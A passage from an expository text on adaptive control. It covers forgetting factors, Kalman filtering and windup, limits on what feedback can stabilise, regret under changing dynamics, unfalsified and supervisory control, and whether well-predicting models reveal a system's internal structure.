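The first term is the noise, which shrinks as the window gets longer. The second is the lag, which grows because the parameter has changed since the older measurements were taken. The sum is smallest at N = √(3r/q). With r = 1 and q = 0.01, the best window is about 17 measurements and the error is about 0.12, compared with 1 for a single measurement. With q = 1, the formula gives a window of less than two measurements, which is too short for it to be accurate. An exact calculation gives an error of 0.75 for an average of two, so averaging helps much less.

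Another method multiplies the weight of all old data by a *forgetting factor* λ at every step. The estimate then relies on roughly the last 1/(1 − λ) steps, or 100 steps when λ = 0.99. The *Kalman filter* instead tracks the variance P of its own estimate. It adds q to P at every step, since the parameter may have moved, and gives each new measurement the weight P/(P + r). If the noise and the movements are Gaussian, no estimator has a smaller error. The filter's error is 0.095 in the slow example and 0.62 in the fast one.

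The Kalman filter needs values for q and r, which the designer often has to guess. A filter tuned for q = 0.01 has an error of about 4.6 if q is really 1, much worse than using no averaging at all. The opposite mistake gives an error of only about 0.45. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) similarly favors faster tracking for cars on roads with changing grip, arguing that it is worth the loss of accuracy. Designers can also combine the methods. *Performance Enhancement of the Recursive Least Squares Algorithms with Rank Two Updates* (2025) uses a forgetting factor inside a sliding window to follow sudden events on a power grid.

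### When no new data arrive

A forgetting factor λ discards old information at a fixed rate, even when no new information replaces it. Without new information, the estimator becomes extremely sensitive to the next measurement, a problem called *estimator windup*. *Adaptive Koopman Predictive Control without Persistent Excitation via Matrix Normal Invariant Priors* (2026) explains this by writing least squares as a Kalman filter. Between measurements, forgetting divides the covariance P by λ instead of adding q to it, so P grows exponentially when no new information arrives.

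Suppose the controller for the aircraft with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 knows a and estimates b with a forgetting factor of 0.95. As long as the elevator moves by about one degree at every step, P stays near 0.05, in units where the noise has variance 1. If the air then becomes calm and the elevator stays still for 200 steps, P grows by about 5% per step and reaches about 1,400. When the elevator next moves, by a tenth of a degree, a gust of a twentieth of a degree in the wrong direction lowers the estimate of b from 0.5 to 0.03. Certainty equivalence then sets the gain at about 29, which multiplies the next error by about −13.5. In a Kalman filter with the same P in normal operation, P would have reached only about 0.6 during the quiet period, and the same gust would have changed the estimate by 0.003.

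Windup can cause the same sudden failure as bursting, but the estimate may stay exactly right until the next measurement instead of drifting during the quiet period, as it does in bursting. Models with many parameters are especially vulnerable to windup. *Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) points out that some terms in these models respond only in one part of the plant's range, so the data contain little information about their parameters while the plant operates elsewhere.

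*Variable forgetting*, used by one of the rules in *Adaptive arrival cost update for improving Moving Horizon Estimation performance* (2026), raises λ toward 1 when the signals are quiet. *Directional forgetting*, one of the methods compared in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020), discards old information only in directions where new data arrive. Both can prevent windup, but neither reveals whether the parameters changed during the quiet period. *A Numerical Investigation of Indirect Adaptive Predictive Control with Structure-Informed Nonlinear Regressors* (2026) notes that forgetting does not create excitation. If ordinary operation is not informative enough, the controller must therefore keep probing to track a changing plant.

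### Changes that no controller can follow

Some plants change too unpredictably for any controller, even one that knows all the possible parameter values. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, gives an exact condition for the plant

y(t+1) = A·y(t) + u(t) + noise

where A switches between two values, A₁ and A₂, with probability p at each step. The controller can keep the average squared output bounded if and only if

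(A₂ − A₁)²·p·(1 − p) < 1

If p is 0.5, the two values must be less than 2 apart. They can be 10 apart if p is 0.01, and also if p is 0.99, because a parameter that switches at almost every step is nearly as predictable as one that hardly ever does. Even if the last output shows which value A had then, the controller has to choose its input before it knows the next one, so the best it can do is cancel the expected value of A. The variance that remains is the left-hand side of the condition, and it multiplies the squared output at every step.

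### Plants that outrun their estimates without changing

A plant can also be impossible to stabilise when its parameters are constant, if its output can grow faster than the estimates improve. Guo's best-known example, from a 1997 paper, is

y(t+1) = θ·f(y(t)) + u(t) + noise

Here θ is an unknown constant and f is a known function that grows like yᵇ when y is large, where b is now an exponent. If b is less than 4, least squares with certainty equivalence stabilises the plant, and the extra control cost due to learning grows only as log T. If b is 4 or more, every *feedback law*, meaning any rule that computes the input from the outputs so far, has a positive chance of letting the output grow faster than exponentially.

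A rough calculation shows why the limit is 4. During a burst of growth, most of the information about θ comes from the largest previous output, so with noise of size 1 the error in the estimate of θ is about 1/y(t−1)ᵇ. The controller's input cancels everything except this error multiplied by f(y(t)), so the next output is about

(y(t)/y(t−1))ᵇ

Suppose that gusts have pushed the output from 10 to 100. With b = 3, the next outputs are about 1,000, 1,000 and 1, so the burst ends. With b = 4, they are about 10,000 and 100 million, and each later output is roughly the square of the one before. The estimate of θ still converges to the true value, but too slowly to stop the output from growing.

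This result depends on noise, because without it the controller could calculate θ exactly after one step. Guo assumes Gaussian noise, which occasionally produces very large gusts, but Li and Xie, in *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, find the same limit of 4 for bounded noise in the worst case. With many unknown parameters, the limit can be only slightly above 1. The aircraft is a linear plant, with an exponent of 1, so these limits don't apply to it.

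Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, drop the assumption that the designer knows f. Their plant is

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + noise

where the noise is bounded and f can be any function with limited steepness. Its steepness is limited by L if, for any slope slightly above L, two outputs a distance d apart lead to next values that differ by no more than that slope times d, plus a constant. Xie and Guo prove that one feedback law can stabilise all such plants if and only if

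L < 3/2 + √2 ≈ 2.91

Above this value, every feedback law fails to stabilise some plant in the class, even though cancelling f would stabilise any of them if f were known.

Their stabilising law predicts f from the nearest earlier output and aims for the middle of the range visited so far. Suppose this range has length R and the latest output lies a distance d outside the previous range. The prediction can then be wrong by up to L·d, so the next output can extend the range by another L·d − R/2. Starting with R = 1 and d = 1, and ignoring noise, the worst case develops like this:

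| Steepness L | Range at the start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 4 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 21.9 | 48.8 |

With L = 2, every new output is eventually close enough to one the controller has already seen, so the range of outputs stops growing. With L = 3, each prediction error is larger than the last. Solving the recursion shows that the growth no longer dies out once L reaches exactly 3/2 + √2.

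According to Liu's 2026 preprint, *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, the limit is much tighter for plants with many interacting variables. Liu proves that the threshold never rises as variables are added and approaches 1. It is below 1.141 for 100 variables and below 1.02 for 1,000. A plant with L below 1 stays bounded without control, so with 1,000 variables a learning controller can be guaranteed to stabilise only slightly more plants than a controller that does nothing.

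These are worst-case results over very broad classes of functions. A designer usually knows more about a plant than its steepness, and Xie and Guo show that extra information, such as a way to work out f(−y) from f(y), raises the threshold. The theorems also describe outputs that grow without limit, whereas a real plant's equations stop applying once it saturates or breaks.

### Regret that never levels off

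Even when a changing plant can be stabilised, learning it may add to the control cost indefinitely. For example, the aircraft in the regret calculation, which has a penalty on elevator movement, could have a b that changes at each step by a random amount of about 0.001. The best constant probing is then about 0.08 degrees, and the probe and the remaining error in b together add about 0.03 to the cost per step. This is only 1.4% of the aircraft's ordinary cost, but it continues for as long as the aircraft flies, so regret grows in proportion to time instead of its square root. The added cost per step grows as the cube root of the variance of the changes, so changes ten times larger make it about 4.6 times as large.

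Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems*, prove that some such loss is unavoidable in general. They define the *system variability* V as the average squared difference between the plant's response at each moment and its average response over the whole period. For some plants, the expected regret of any algorithm is at least

C·T·√V

where C is a positive constant. Regret can therefore grow more slowly than T only if V shrinks as the period gets longer. The benchmark is a fixed policy that reacts directly to the disturbances. In the plants used for the proof, the effect of the input changes randomly at every step, so the learner cannot separate the disturbance from the effect of its own input. When the controller knows in advance how the plant will change, other work shows that regret can grow more slowly than T however large V is.

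Minasyan and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret is at most about T·√V + T^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. It divides time into short blocks and probes in a randomly chosen fraction T^(−1/3) of them, about 5% for 10,000 steps. The same kind of bound holds on every stretch of time within the period. If the plant jumps occasionally and is constant in between, V is zero between jumps, leaving only the T^(2/3) term there. No algorithm can guarantee regret that is small relative to the length of every stretch, however short, because probing often enough to catch brief changes would add too much regret the rest of the time.

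These results depend on the benchmark. Minasyan and colleagues show that regret against the best fixed feedback gain can grow more slowly than T, provided every candidate gain stabilises the changing plant. But the improvement is tiny if there are many variables, and their algorithm requires an impractical amount of computation. Even if the designer knows all the changes in advance, finding a nearly optimal fixed gain is *NP-hard* in general, meaning no efficient method is known.

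It also helps if the controller can choose when the system changes. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan and Etesami, 2026) studies a plant with several unknown modes. The controller decides when to switch but finds out only then which mode comes next. Regret grows roughly as the 3/4 power of the number of switches, plus the number of switches that tend to raise the control cost of later ones.

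### Slowing the plant, limiting its changes, or not learning

Learning has to be faster than the plant's changes but slower than the control loop, so one option is to slow the plant or make the controller act more often. Measuring faster helps only if the controller can also act faster. Guo gives limits for a plant that runs continuously while the controller measures it and sets a new input every h seconds. Suppose the plant's unknown dynamics can push its state away at a rate of up to L times the state's size, plus a constant. A single controller can stabilise all such plants when L·h is below log 4, or about 1.39, and no controller can when L·h is above 7.53. The range in between was still an open question when Guo wrote. With L = 2 per second, an interval of 0.6 seconds is short enough and an interval of 4 seconds is too long.

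Another option is to restrict how much the plant can change. Bartos, Köhler and their co-authors prove stability for a linear plant with changing parameters. Their method uses a simple estimator and certainty equivalence, and needs no probing or safe starting controller. The total squared state over any period is at most a constant multiple of the sum of the initial errors, the total squared disturbances and the total distance the parameters move. If the parameters never stop moving, the state stays bounded but need not settle. The theorem requires the parameters to stay in a known, sufficiently small set, and they say the required size is difficult to calculate in practice.

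In a simulation of a quadrotor with changing wind and an unknown moment of inertia, the method brought the quadrotor to rest when the wind died down and kept it from diverging when the wind kept reversing. A fixed controller based on the initial estimates failed, but it is a weak comparison because its designer used one wrong estimate instead of the whole range of possible values. In a linearised version of the simulation, the estimates approached the true parameters only when the controller added a probing signal. When people cause the changes, as when firms replace the AI models that act for them, rules could limit how often or how abruptly they do so.

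If neither option is available, the designer can use a *fixed robust controller*, which doesn't learn and performs worse near the ends of its range. A gain of 1 keeps the unstable aircraft stable however quickly b changes, provided that b stays between 0.2 and 2.2 and a small distance from both limits, because each step then shrinks the error regardless of what b was before. In plants with several variables, the designer has to check sequences of changes as well as each value.

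## Can a good controller be picked without building a model?

A designer who cannot find one fixed controller for every plausible plant can prepare several and use measurements to choose among them. This avoids fitting a model while the plant runs, a model that could become inaccurate when the controller changes. However, it is difficult to judge a controller that is not running.

### Testing a controller without switching it on

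Safonov and Tsao (1997), in *The unfalsified control concept and learning*, showed how to do this with data recorded under a different controller. Take a feedback rule that follows a command, u = K·(r − y), where r is the pitch the pilot asks for. Given a recorded input and output, we can work out which command would have made any other gain K produce the same input at the same moment:

r̃ = y + u/K

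If gain K had been running with r̃ as the pilot's command, the elevator would have moved exactly as it did, and in the same gusts the aircraft would have responded the same way. The old record therefore also describes an experiment on K. If the recorded output is an unacceptable response to r̃, the engineer can reject, or *falsify*, K. A controller that has not yet been falsified is *unfalsified*.

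Suppose the unstable aircraft, with a = 1.2 and b = 0.5, starts level in still air. The pilot asks for 2 degrees and the gain is 1. The engineer, who knows neither a nor b, requires the pitch to be within half a degree of the command one step after it is given. Three steps of data are enough to test four gains:

| Output y | Input u | Next output | Implied command, K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 |
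| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1.7 | 0.3 | 2.19 | 2.3 | 2 | 1.85 | 1.76 |
| Largest miss | | | 3 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.6 |

Only the gain of 2 passes. A gain of 5 would have made the pitch oscillate, with swings growing by 30% at every step, and the engineer can discard it without connecting it. The calculation does not use the plant's equations, so it would work the same way for a nonlinear plant.

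Passing is weaker evidence than failing. The gain of 2 has passed only for the commands in its column, which are all 1.85 degrees or less. With a command of 3 degrees, it would settle 0.75 degrees too high and fail.

A steady record can be misleading. If the aircraft stays at a gain of 1, it settles at 3.33 degrees with the elevator at −1.33. Suppose the record begins only then. For the gain of 2, the implied command is 2.67, which misses by 0.67 and fails. For the gain of 5, it is 3.07, which misses by only 0.27. The gain of 5 is the only one of the four that passes, and it destabilises the aircraft. That loop does have a resting point at 3.33 degrees, but it is unstable, and the record contains no gust that would show this. Once the gain of 5 is connected, the deviation caused by a gust of a tenth of a degree grows past the tolerance within four steps, and the gain fails on the new data.

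For controllers with internal dynamics, finding the implied command means running the controller backwards, which can be unstable. Tiny measurement errors then make the implied command grow without limit, whatever the plant does. Versions of the method up to 2005 excluded such controllers. *Unfalsified Adaptive Control* (Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon, 2007) removes the restriction by splitting each controller into two stable parts, one that acts on the output and one that can be run backwards without instability.

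### Keeping score for a bank of models

A related method, *supervisory control*, does use models, but it chooses among ready-made ones instead of fitting one. Stephen Morse developed it in the 1990s. As Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse explain in *Overcoming the limitations of adaptive control by means of logic-based switching*, the designer prepares a list of models and a controller for each. While the plant runs, every model predicts the output, and a program called the *supervisor* keeps a running score of each model's errors:

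μ_p(t) = ∫ e^(−2λ(t−s))·e_p(s)² ds, with the integral running from 0 to t

Here e_p is the prediction error of model p, and λ sets how quickly old errors lose weight. The supervisor connects the controller paired with the lowest-scoring model, which is certainty equivalence applied to a list of models.

If two scores are nearly equal, this rule can switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call *chattering*. One remedy is a *dwell time*, a minimum wait after each switch. The other is *hysteresis*, where the supervisor switches only when the current model's score is at least 1 + h times the lowest score, for some positive h. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, prefer hysteresis because a fixed wait can leave a failing controller in place. In a nonlinear plant, the output may become infinite before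 the wait ends.

After the aircraft with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 has flown with a gain of 1, the true model and the false one with a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 have equal scores because their predictions were identical. The supervisor may well switch to the false model's gain of 5, which multiplies the pitch error by −1.6 at each step. The false model predicts that the error will vanish, so its prediction is wrong by 1.6 times the current error.

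If both scores start at 10, the pitch error starts at one degree and h is 0.5, the false model's score rises to 12.6 and then 19.1, ignoring new gusts. The second score is more than 1.5 times the true model's 10, so the supervisor switches after two steps, when the error has reached 2.6 degrees. Running the wrong controller produces the data that leads to the switch. If old errors never lost weight and both scores had reached 1,000, the switch would take seven steps and the error would grow 27-fold.

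### What the proofs guarantee

The proofs require that at least one model on the list predicts well and that each controller stabilises its own model. If the connected controller's model predicts well, the plant behaves like that model and settles. If the plant does not settle, the model's errors must be large, and its score rises until the supervisor replaces the controller.

The argument also needs a limit on switching, because rapid changes between stable loops can be destabilising. For m candidates, Hespanha and colleagues prove that the number of switches in any period is at most

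1 + m + m·log(R)/log(1 + h)

where R is the score of any chosen model at the end of the period divided by the lowest score at its start. Both scores are scaled up by e^(2λt), so that they can only grow. With ten candidates, h = 0.5 and R = 100, the limit is 124 switches. A larger h reduces the limit but makes the supervisor slower to drop a bad controller.

Without noise or unmodelled dynamics, the right model's scaled score stops growing, so switching ends after a finite time and the output goes to zero exponentially. With bounded noise and disturbances, switching may never end, but every signal stays bounded, and the designer does not need to know how large the disturbances are. The average time between switches is then at least log(1 + h)/(2λm) for m candidates, or about two seconds for ten candidates with h = 0.5 and λ = 0.01 per second.

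With unmodelled dynamics, the signals stay bounded if those dynamics are small enough, and how small depends on how far from rest the plant starts. All three results assume a linear plant whose parameters lie in a known range, and none requires persistent excitation. There is less theory for nonlinear plants. For a wheeled robot that has to park itself, the proof covers only a finite list of possible parameters, and the method has only been simulated for a continuous range.

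Switching also avoids a problem that can arise with continuous adjustment. If the unstable aircraft's elevator may be wired backwards, an estimate of b that moves gradually from −0.5 to 0.5 has to pass through zero, where the elevator has no effect in the model and no gain can stabilise it. A supervisor can jump directly from one value to the other. The tutorial by Hespanha and colleagues also simulates a flexible arm whose load and sensor position are unknown. The arm's equations cannot be written as a finite model in terms of those two numbers, which rules out ordinary parameter estimation, but 18 standard controllers covered the whole range of loads and sensor positions.

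### When the supervisor connects a bad controller

These guarantees mostly concern the system's eventual behavior. If a wrong controller multiplies an aircraft's pitch error by 1.6 at each step, a one-degree error grows to about 10 degrees in five steps. If the supervisor then tries two more equally bad controllers for five steps each, the total growth exceeds a factor of 1,000, and the aircraft breaks up long before the supervisor reaches the good one.

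Dehghani and colleagues show that unfalsified control can even replace a good controller with a bad one. Their plant, 1/(s − 1), is unstable, and the two candidates are a gain of 2, which stabilises it, and a gain of 0.5, which does not. The gain of 2 is connected at the start. The algorithm ranks the candidates by a cost function from the literature:

V = largest value so far of (‖u‖² + ‖r̃ − y‖²)/(‖r̃‖² + α)

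Here ‖u‖² is the total squared input so far, and likewise for the other signals, and α is a small positive constant. With a dwell time of five seconds, the algorithm removed the good gain after the first five seconds in every case they report:

| Starting output | Time with the bad gain connected | Largest input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 seconds | 4 |
| 2 | 10 seconds | 55 |
| 10 | 20 seconds | 7,483 |
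| 120 | 35 seconds | 1,228,000 |

A larger starting output makes things worse because it raises the good gain's cost. From an output of 10, the good gain has to apply a large input while the command is still close to zero, which makes its ratio very large. V keeps the largest value so far, so the good gain's cost never comes back down. For the bad gain, the same data imply a starting command of −30, so the same input is not large relative to the command. The bad gain then stays connected until its cost exceeds the good gain's.

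Shortening the dwell time does not reliably reduce how long a bad gain stays connected. Starting from zero, the bad gain was connected for a total of 5 seconds with a dwell time of 5 seconds, 7 seconds with a dwell time of 1 second, and 2.5 seconds with a dwell time of 0.1 seconds. The number of switches rose from two to four to six across these three cases. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that no universal limit exists on how long a bad controller can stay connected, although there is one if the dwell time is fixed and the starting output is bounded.

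### Limiting the damage

Defenders of unfalsified control can point to *cost detectability*, the property that the final controller's cost stays bounded exactly when the data show no sign of instability. The cost function V has this property if the candidates can be run backwards safely and at least one stabilises the plant. The algorithm then reaches a stabilising controller after finitely many switches, as it did in every row of the table. Dehghani and colleagues accept this and write that their example should not be mistaken for instability. But detection works only for the controller in the loop, and they also prove that a destabilising candidate's cost can stay bounded forever if it is never connected.

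As a modest fix, they suggest setting a maximum acceptable cost and choosing only among candidates below it. A ratio of 100 between the squared input and the squared command, for example, would disqualify a controller. The limit disqualifies every candidate if it is too low, and it needs special tuning when the plant starts away from rest.

*Safe switching* rules check a candidate against every plant that could have produced the data. After the flight with a gain of 1, the engineer knows that a − b = 0.4. If the engineer also knows that b lies between 0 and 1, any new gain k multiplies the error by 0.4 + b·(1 − k), which stays between −1 and 1 for every such b if k is between 0.4 and 2.4. The best gain of 1.8 is allowed, and the gain of 5 is not. The engineer can then calculate b from data recorded at 1.8, which may allow larger changes. Without the limit on b, only the current gain is certain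 to be safe.

Another option is to fall back on the old controller when a trial goes badly. If the supervisor switches back as soon as the pitch error exceeds 4 degrees, a trial of the gain of 5 that starts with an error of one degree ends after three steps, at 4.1 degrees. The old gain of 1 then brings the error below one degree in two more steps. The backup plans of Naveed and colleagues work similarly. In the example by Dehghani and colleagues, a safe fallback was running from the start, but the algorithm had no way to determine that it was safe.

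Without such prior knowledge, the penalty may be unavoidable. Dehghani and colleagues concede that perhaps no algorithm that also assumed nothing about the plant could do better. Likewise, in the plants that Rantzer studied, no controller can avoid a penalty for not knowing the plant in advance.

### A good candidate and a good test

Both methods can correct a controller without an accurate model of the plant, but the list of candidates must include an adequate one. Jun and Safonov write in *Controller Parameter Adaptation Algorithm Using Unfalsified Control Theory and Gradient Method* that unfalsified control offers no systematic way to choose the list. The data may rule out every candidate on a short list, while a long list requires heavy computation.

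In supervisory control, a designer who knows the range of the parameters can choose controllers more systematically by dividing the range into pieces small enough for one robust controller each. For the unstable aircraft with a = 1.2, a fixed gain keeps the multiplier between −0.8 and 0.8 over a fivefold range of b, so gains of 8, 1.6 and 0.32 cover every b from 0.05 to 6.25. But the number of controllers grows quickly with the number of unknown parameters. Five parameters with three pieces each need up to 243 controllers, and the limit on the number of switches grows in proportion. Choosing the pieces also requires knowledge of the plant that these methods were meant to do without.

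Jun and Safonov avoid the list by starting from a single gain and adjusting it until the recorded data pass the test. In their simulations, the final gain depended strongly on the test. For the plant 1/(s² + 2s) and a starting gain of 0.1, a limit on the accumulated squared error led to a gain of about 177, while a limit on the error at each moment led to 2.77. The output overshoots a sudden change in the command by 79% with the first gain and 9% with the second. The implied error is r̃ − y = u/K, so for any record a larger K makes it look smaller. Checking against the data could not correct this, because each gain had passed its test.

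Like the self-tuning regulator, a supervisor can settle on the right controller while relying on a false model. If a false model on the list has the same minimum variance gain as the real aircraft, its predictions match the true model's exactly while that gain is connected, so its score gives no reason to replace it. The mistake matters only if the designer later changes the goal, for example to reduce elevator movement, and computes a new gain from the same model.

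## Does a model that predicts well show how the system works?

A model can predict a plant's output perfectly and still be wrong about how the plant works inside. A self-tuning regulator can control the plant well with such a model, but an engineer who uses the model to repair or redesign the plant may make the wrong change.

### Three models of one room

A heated room that loses heat through an outside wall obeys, to a good approximation,

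C·dT/dt = (Tout − T)/R + q

T is the room's temperature, Tout is the outside temperature and q is the heater's power. C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the room by one degree. R is the wall's thermal resistance, the number of degrees each kilowatt of heating keeps the room above the outside temperature. *Data-driven estimation of design heating loads for HVAC equipment sizing* (2026) explains that heat in this equation corresponds to electric charge and temperature to voltage.

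A *white-box model* uses this equation with values of R and C calculated from the building's materials and dimensions. A *grey-box model* keeps the equation but estimates R and C from measurements. A *black-box model* uses only the measurements. For example, an engineer could fit hourly records with

T(t+1) = α·T(t) + β·Tout(t) + γ·q(t)

without considering walls at all. If q and Tout stay constant within each hour, this predicts exactly as well as the physical equation, whose solution over one hour has the same form, with

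α = e^(−1/(R·C)), β = 1 − α, γ = R·(1 − α)

Suppose R is 5 degrees per kilowatt and C is 2 kilowatt-hours per degree. Then α is 0.905, β is 0.095 and γ is 0.476. An engineer who knows the physical form can recover R and C from these values, since γ/β gives R and the logarithm of α then gives C.

The answer depends on that form being right. Suppose only a fraction η of the heater's power reaches the room. Then γ is η·R·(1 − α), and the records determine only the products R·C and η·R. A perfect heater in a room with R = 5 and C = 2 produces the same records as a heater that wastes half its power in a room with R = 10 and C = 1. Keeping either room 20 degrees warmer than outside takes 4 kilowatts. A perfect new heater would halve that in the second room but make no difference in the first. The black-box equation predicts the temperature perfectly in both rooms, but the owner can't use it to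 decide whether to replace the heater.

### Why prediction never fixes the inner structure

The same ambiguity affects every linear model with internal variables. Collect these variables in a list x, and write the model as

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t), y(t) = C·x(t)

where A, B and C are now matrices. Take any invertible matrix S and define new internal variables z = S·x. Substituting x = S⁻¹·z gives

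z(t+1) = (S·A·S⁻¹)·z(t) + (S·B)·u(t), y(t) = (C·S⁻¹)·z(t)

If the plant starts at rest, the effect of an input on the output k + 1 steps later is C·Aᵏ·B in the first model. In the second it is

(C·S⁻¹)·(S·A·S⁻¹)ᵏ·(S·B) = C·Aᵏ·B

because every S⁻¹ cancels the S beside it. The two models therefore predict the same output for every possible input, and no amount of probing can separate them. A plant that does not start at rest makes no difference, because z(0) = S·x(0) gives the second model a matching start.

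The two descriptions can look quite different. In one, the input feeds a first store, which keeps half its contents at each step and feeds a second store, which keeps 80%. The output is the second store's contents. In the other, the input feeds both stores directly, neither affects the other, and the output is their difference divided by 0.3. After a single unit of input, both output 0, 1, 1.3 and 1.29 over the next four steps. Blocking the flow between the stores would stop the output in the first plant, but the second plant has no such flow.

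Every version shares some properties, including the rates at which disturbances die out (here 0.5 and 0.8 per step). To learn more, the engineer has to measure an internal variable, change something inside the plant or know its physical form. Neural networks have a similar problem. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) gives conditions under which a network trained to predict the next observation recovers the true hidden variables, but only up to a rotation or reflection.

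### What physical knowledge adds, and when it misleads

A grey-box model has less to learn, so it needs less data. *Digital Twin for Grey Box modeling of Multistory residential building thermal dynamics* (2024) fitted one to 764 measurements taken 15 minutes apart, about eight days of data. Physical knowledge can also make up for a lack of variation in the data. If the outside temperature stays at 5 degrees for a week while the heater's power varies, a black-box model with a constant term cannot separate the effect of the outside temperature from the constant, and may set β to zero. The grey-box model gets β from α, since the equation requires them to add up to 1.

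But the grey-box model is also wrong wherever its equation is wrong. Suppose the room shares an inside wall, also with R = 5, with a neighbour's flat that is always at 20 degrees. The engineer ignores this wall, takes C = 2 from the building's plans and estimates R from the power that holds the room at 20 degrees when it is freezing outside. No heat flows between the flats when both are at 20 degrees, so the estimate of 5 is correct for the outside wall. When the heating fails, the model predicts that the room will cool further than it does, because it leaves out the heat from next door. A black-box model with a constant term would include this heat if it were fitted to records in which the room temperature, the outside temperature and the heating had all varied, but it would not identify the source.

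| Situation | Actual temperature | Grey-box prediction | Black-box prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single room, heater at 3 kW, cold spell of −10 degrees after a week at 5 | settles at 5 degrees | 5 | 20 |
| Room beside a warm flat, ten hours after the heating fails at 0 degrees outside | 11.4 degrees | 7.4 | 11.4 |

Research on buildings is divided in much the same way. *Development and Experimental Evaluation of Grey-Box Models* (2019), which studies a small heating and power system, favours grey-box models partly because neural networks generalise less well. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) argues that black-box models usually perform better when there is enough data, and that estimates of R and C are sensitive to data quality. *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021) notes that more complex grey-box models generalise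 worse, so adding physical detail does not necessarily help.

There can also be a direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretation. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) compares a mechanistic model of students' learning with two methods that only predict the next answer. The mechanistic model was less accurate than one method on all three data sets and less accurate than the other on two, but one can prove which observations would determine its parameters. A mechanistic form alone is not enough to show how a system works, however. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026), on models in biology, argues that a fitted structure is informative about mechanisms only if the model is constrained enough to exclude rival explanations. Software that generates equations automatically makes candidate models easier to produce but not easier to tell apart.

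### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts well has learned the law behind its data. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in each sequence. On systems it had not seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation.

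They then trained the network further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions elsewhere were poor. In a larger test, they used software to search for a short formula that fit the network's force predictions. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One depended on a mass but not on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law on all five samples.

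One objection is that the task was unfair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so nobody could work out the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by revealing two force values for each test system, which left only the effect of distance to learn. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was still wrong.

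Their tests on the board game Othello suggest that such a network learns little more than the distinctions it needs to predict the next move. Networks that nearly always predicted legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. Similarly, the aircraft's minimum variance controller needs only the ratio of a to b.

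*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn which symbols were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, which gave better predictions. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, its internal signals encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly, and with two positions the reverse was true.

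The network that fitted ellipses predicted better than the one that encoded the force, so choosing the most accurate model would have meant rejecting the Newtonian one. The researchers obtained the Newtonian version by restricting the network to two positions, a grey-box assumption they could make because they already knew that Newton's equation needs no more. The assumption also depends on their simplified data, in which every sun has the same mass. If the masses varied, two positions would not determine the next one. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian version would work better in unfamiliar situations, but their experiments do not test this.

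### Agents that must contain a predictive model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that seems to point the other way. Their environment has finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. An agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, possibly with alternatives, and always achieves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible chance of success. They prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

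√(2·P·(1 − P)/((n − 1)·(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps.

The proof infers the system's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that an action in state s leads to state s′ with unknown probability P. A researcher gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: by trying the action 100 times and reaching s′ at most 30 times, or by trying it 100 times and reaching s′ more than 30 times. The agent's first move commits it to one of the two, and a competent agent has to pick the more likely one whenever their probabilities differ greatly. The researcher repeats this with other thresholds. If the agent's choice switches at a threshold of about 30, P is about 0.3.

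Having many goals is essential. The two aircraft that share a best gain of 2.4 when only pitch matters have best gains of 1.17 and 0.20 when elevator movement is penalized as heavily as pitch error. A controller must therefore distinguish the two aircraft to perform well on both goals, but not to perform well on the first alone. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals one step ahead need not contain any information about the probabilities.

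In a simulation with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents could handle longer goals.

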